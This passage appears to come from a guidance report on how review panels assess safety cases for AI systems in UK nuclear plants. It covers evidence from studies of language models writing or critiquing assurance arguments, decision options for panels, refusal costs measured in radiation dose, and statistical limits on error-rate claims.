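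The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The method is therefore better at showing that a review was poor than at proving it was thorough. It also cannot count flaws that no document would reveal, such as the two missing plants.

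### Language models as writers and reviewers

Some researchers hope that large language models could write safety arguments or look for defeaters in them. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for scientific support for these proposals. They found 14 works. (Adelard's summary of the study gives the number as 42 or more, but the researchers' own slides give 14.) Seven works proposed using a model to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal notation. Some proposed more than one use.

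Eight of the 14 works described a test of whether the idea worked. Four quizzed a model on the notations that safety engineers use, asking, for example, how many elements a diagram can contain. The answers are in manuals that anyone can find online. Six compared a model's output with something a person had written. In one of these, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and reported that it completely identified more than half of the known defeaters.

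Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not shown that the approach works, and that it might reduce safety or fail to save money. The human-written examples were older than the models' training data, so the models might have been reproducing text from their training. The examples were also small, came from academic papers, and lacked most of the detail in a real safety case. As an example of a plausible but useless answer, Graydon and Lehman described a search for safety cases for "PES", which in this field means programmable electronic systems. The search produced an AI summary about personal protective equipment.

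Language models have improved considerably since these studies, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model could find. The NASA researchers also objected that someone has to supervise the model's output. That is still true of better models, and nobody knows how well people do it. Supervising an argument is a different task from writing one, and a tired engineer may accept a fluent paragraph without working through the reasoning.

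The effort of writing a safety case may be useful. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguished engineers who produce a good safety case because they struggle with it from those who produce one despite struggling. A model that took over the unhelpful struggle would save time, but if it took over the useful struggle, the licensee might have a better document and a worse understanding of its plant. Graydon and Lehman similarly regard the thinking as the hard part, and think automating the typing may save little.

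A panel could reasonably use a model as an extra reader after its members have written down their own objections. It should check every flaw the model suggests and not be reassured if the model finds none. The NASA researchers suggest a checklist of common defeaters as an alternative, which would be cheaper and easier to inspect. The panel should also ask whether a model wrote the submission, because a clear, well-organised safety case is now much weaker evidence than it used to be that somebody has thought about the system.

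### Five possible decisions

The panel's advice should depend on the kind of gap it has found. The licensee and the regulator then make the formal decisions.

| Decision | Kind of gap | Example for the weld system |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The evidence contradicts the claim, or an error could do serious harm and no practicable test or guard would change that | It finds only 60 of 100 serious defects |
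| Ask for specified evidence | A known test or document could settle the matter | The test contained only ten defective welds |
| Accept for advice only | Performance is uncertain, but a person can do the whole task without the AI | A radiographer reads every film before seeing the AI's answer |
| Accept with guards and limits | Nobody can substantiate the AI's reliability, but the rest of the system can contain its errors | The AI clears films only for pipes whose failure would harm nobody |
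| Accept in full | No remaining doubt could change the decision | The AI clears films for every weld in the claim, after enough tests on each important type of defect |

Panels can easily choose the wrong remedy. If the licensee has nobody who understands the system, another thousand test films won't help, and the panel should make trained staff a condition of acceptance. If the supplier won't reveal its data, an independent test may provide most of the missing evidence. If the labels are wrong, more films with labels from the same experts will only make the wrong result look more precise.

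When a panel asks for more evidence, it should specify the test, the pass mark and when it will decide. For the weld system, the panel might ask for a test on 76 fresh defects with no more than three misses, and promise a decision within a month of the results. If it asks only for "further assurance", the licensee can't tell what would be enough, and the request has the effect of a refusal that the panel never has to justify.

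Acceptance for advice is suitable only if a person still makes the decision. A system that determines which films nobody will read is making a decision itself, even if the submission calls its output advice. Full acceptance is unlikely in the near future for any learned component whose failure could have serious consequences, because research for ONR has not found suitable ways to assure such components.

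Refusal should also be an ordinary outcome. The UK Civil Aviation Authority told ONR and the Environment Agency that many applications in its sandbox fail, but that the process still reveals their problems and benefits quickly. Explaining a refusal shows the developer what to change, and is better than giving a vague approval that a licensee might later quote as an endorsement.

### What a refusal costs

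Review panels have a reason to be too cautious. An accident caused by a system they approved will be investigated, but nobody holds an inquiry when they refuse a system and technicians keep receiving the usual radiation dose from doing the work the old way. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* concluded that nuclear regulators "frequently make overly conservative and costly decisions" that are out of proportion to the risk. It also blamed the industry, which has little financial incentive to challenge those decisions. The review covered nuclear regulation as a whole, so it doesn't show that panels have been too strict about AI in particular.

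The panel can roughly estimate the harm that refusal would cause. If ten technicians who work at gloveboxes each receive 5 millisieverts a year, a quarter of the legal limit, their collective dose is 0.05 person-sieverts a year. Radiation protection bodies assume a fatal cancer risk of roughly 5% per sievert, so each year of delay carries about a 1 in 400 chance of causing one death.

Now suppose that a robot would remove this dose but might break the containment, causing a leak with a collective dose of 1 person-sievert. The expected doses are equal if a leak happens once in 20 years. To decide whether the robot would reduce the total dose, the panel therefore needs good evidence that leaks would be much rarer than that, but it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is one in 1,000 years or one in 10,000. A strong containment might provide that evidence without any reliability figure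 for the AI.

The calculation leaves out who receives the dose. Technicians have training, monitoring and some choice about their work, while a leak might expose neighbours who have none of these. The calculation also treats one large exposure as equal to many small ones that add up to the same dose. A panel may have good reasons to give the leak more weight, but it should say how much more.

ONR wants the comparison to cover the system's whole life, including the benefit of dealing with old hazards sooner. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has estimated that autonomous waste sorting could save more than £400 million. That saving isn't a safety benefit unless the plant uses the money or the time to reduce a hazard, for example by emptying a deteriorating waste store earlier.

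### When the present method has a perfect record

A submission may compare the AI with a manual process that has never recorded an error, as the waste-sorting proposal in ONR's 2025–26 sandbox did. A process with no errors in *n* independent cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence (the zero-failure rule).

Suppose that workers have sorted 300 items without an error and the AI system has made two errors in 3,000. The workers' record is compatible with an error rate of up to 1 in 100, and the AI system's with a rate of up to about 1 in 480. Although the workers have the better observed record, the panel has stronger evidence about the AI system than about the people it would replace. The workers may still be more accurate, because their true error rate might be 1 in 10,000, but the licensee hasn't measured the manual process well enough to use it as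 a benchmark.

Recorded errors may also be a fraction of the real ones. If later checks would reveal a share *c* of wrongly sorted items, the limit becomes 3/(*nc*). With 3,000 items and checks that would catch one mistake in five, a record with no errors supports a claimed error rate no lower than 1 in 200. If nobody checks, the record can't support any claim about the error rate. The licensee can often fill this gap cheaply by measuring a random sample of items that workers have already sorted, and testing people and the AI on the same new items.

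### Whether a proven improvement should be enough

Supporters of a comparative standard argue that the panel is choosing between the AI and the present method. If radiographers miss 10% of defects and a fair test shows that the AI misses 5%, refusing the AI leaves more undetected cracks in the plant. Nobody asks for a complete specification of how a radiographer recognises a crack, so it seems inconsistent to reject a more accurate AI for lacking one. A stricter rule may also favour old methods because they were in use first.

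The ALARP test in British law requires more than an improvement. Replacing the human reader with a better-performing AI isn't enough if the plant could use both at modest cost. Adelard doubts that AI could meet this test if it brought only a marginal benefit on some inputs, especially if it also introduced significant new hazards.

The average error rate can also fall while the danger increases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 serious defects are deep cracks, the type most likely to cause a leak. Radiographers miss 100 defects, including ten deep cracks, and the AI misses 50, including 30 deep cracks. The AI misses half as many defects overall but three times as many deep cracks. Identical copies of a model would also miss the same kinds of cracks at every plant that uses it, whereas different radiographers make different mistakes.

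The comparison should also include the risks of recovering from mistakes. Adelard argues that if recovering from an AI failure is far more hazardous than the task itself, using the AI would require more confidence in it than anyone could justify. For example, technicians who enter a contaminated area to free a jammed robot could receive a larger radiation dose in an afternoon than the robot saves them in a year.

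The legal position seems right where a failure could be severe, because a better average is weak evidence about rare, serious errors. The comparative argument is much stronger where any one mistake does little harm and the current way of working regularly injures people. In those cases, a well-measured improvement should usually persuade a panel to accept the system with guards and limits, even if nobody can explain how the model works. The licensee should keep using the old method on a sample of the same work, because nobody can repeat the comparison once the AI has fully replaced that method and the experienced staff have left.
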